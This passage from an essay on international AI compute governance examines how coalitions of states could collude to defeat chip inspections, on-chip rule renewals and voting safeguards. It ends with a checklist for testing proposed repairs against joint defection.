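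Who employs the inspectors matters as much as what equipment they have. If the powers inspect one another, two that are defecting together can each certify that the other is complying. Aarne and Petrie propose safeguards for chip production that would make this harder. Each major bloc would keep a representative at every plant, the devices would go to randomly chosen testing sites, and experts would take apart about one device in a thousand. If someone slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the last check alone would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. None of these checks would find a secret plant.

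Some designs assume that joint defection will not happen. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build one of two processors that check each other, so that neither bloc could use a hidden flaw. Other countries could trust the result only as long as the two blocs did not collude.

Voting rules create a similar weakness. In one version, the rules stored on each chip expire after a set time, and the chip locks unless the leading powers sign new ones. This would act as a deposit that needs no custodian. The arrangement could let a majority extend the old rules, so that no single power could shut down everybody's chips. But three of the five powers are a majority, so any group large enough to gain by racing could keep its own chips running under the old rules after agreeing to stricter ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest a partial remedy, in which the signing devices number every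 signature so that nobody can secretly approve two conflicting sets of rules.

### Limiting private talks

The last remedy keeps every payoff the same but prevents some groups from coordinating a defection. In the laboratory, people who could send only public messages cooperated far more often than people who could also write privately.

Private communication between states is mostly impossible to prevent. Governments have embassies, intelligence services and encrypted lines, and no inspector could show that two of them had not talked. They also have good reasons to talk privately: it can prevent mistaken attacks, and enforcers need secrecy to plan a strike. Cutting channels can even help conspirators, as in the example where two partners could no longer arrange to betray a third.

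States could more realistically restrict what private talks can achieve. The powers could agree that only a meeting of all five may change the limits, that every party receives the inspectors' findings at the same time, and that mixed teams visit each site. Two governments could still plot, but they could not use the arrangement's procedures to do it. For firms, competition law already discourages private deals, and a regulator could attend the meetings where rivals discuss safety standards.

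### A checklist for a proposed repair

1. List the groups that gain by racing before and after the repair. A measure that deters lone racers or groups of three may do nothing about groups of four.
2. Find out whether the repair makes joint racing unprofitable or only makes partners unreliable. In the second case, the arrangement depends on the members' distrust of one another, which may fade.
3. Recalculate with less favourable payoffs. A reward of 9 breaks groups of four when they expect 16 each, but not when they expect 18.
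4. Count how many of the inspectors, custodians and voters could belong to the racing group, and check whether the repair works without them.
5. Follow the money. Look for a way that members could share a reward, recover a fine or profit from a staged breach.
6. Check that whoever must pay, strike or withhold a deposit would still want to do so once a race had begun.
7. Ask what happens if the group stays hidden for a year, and whether anyone inside it would have a reason to speak.
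8. Compare the race that would follow a failure with the race that would have happened anyway. Unlocked chips or a harsher threat could make it worse.
9. Put the repair into the game as new strategies and payoffs, including the option to abuse it, and run both tests again.
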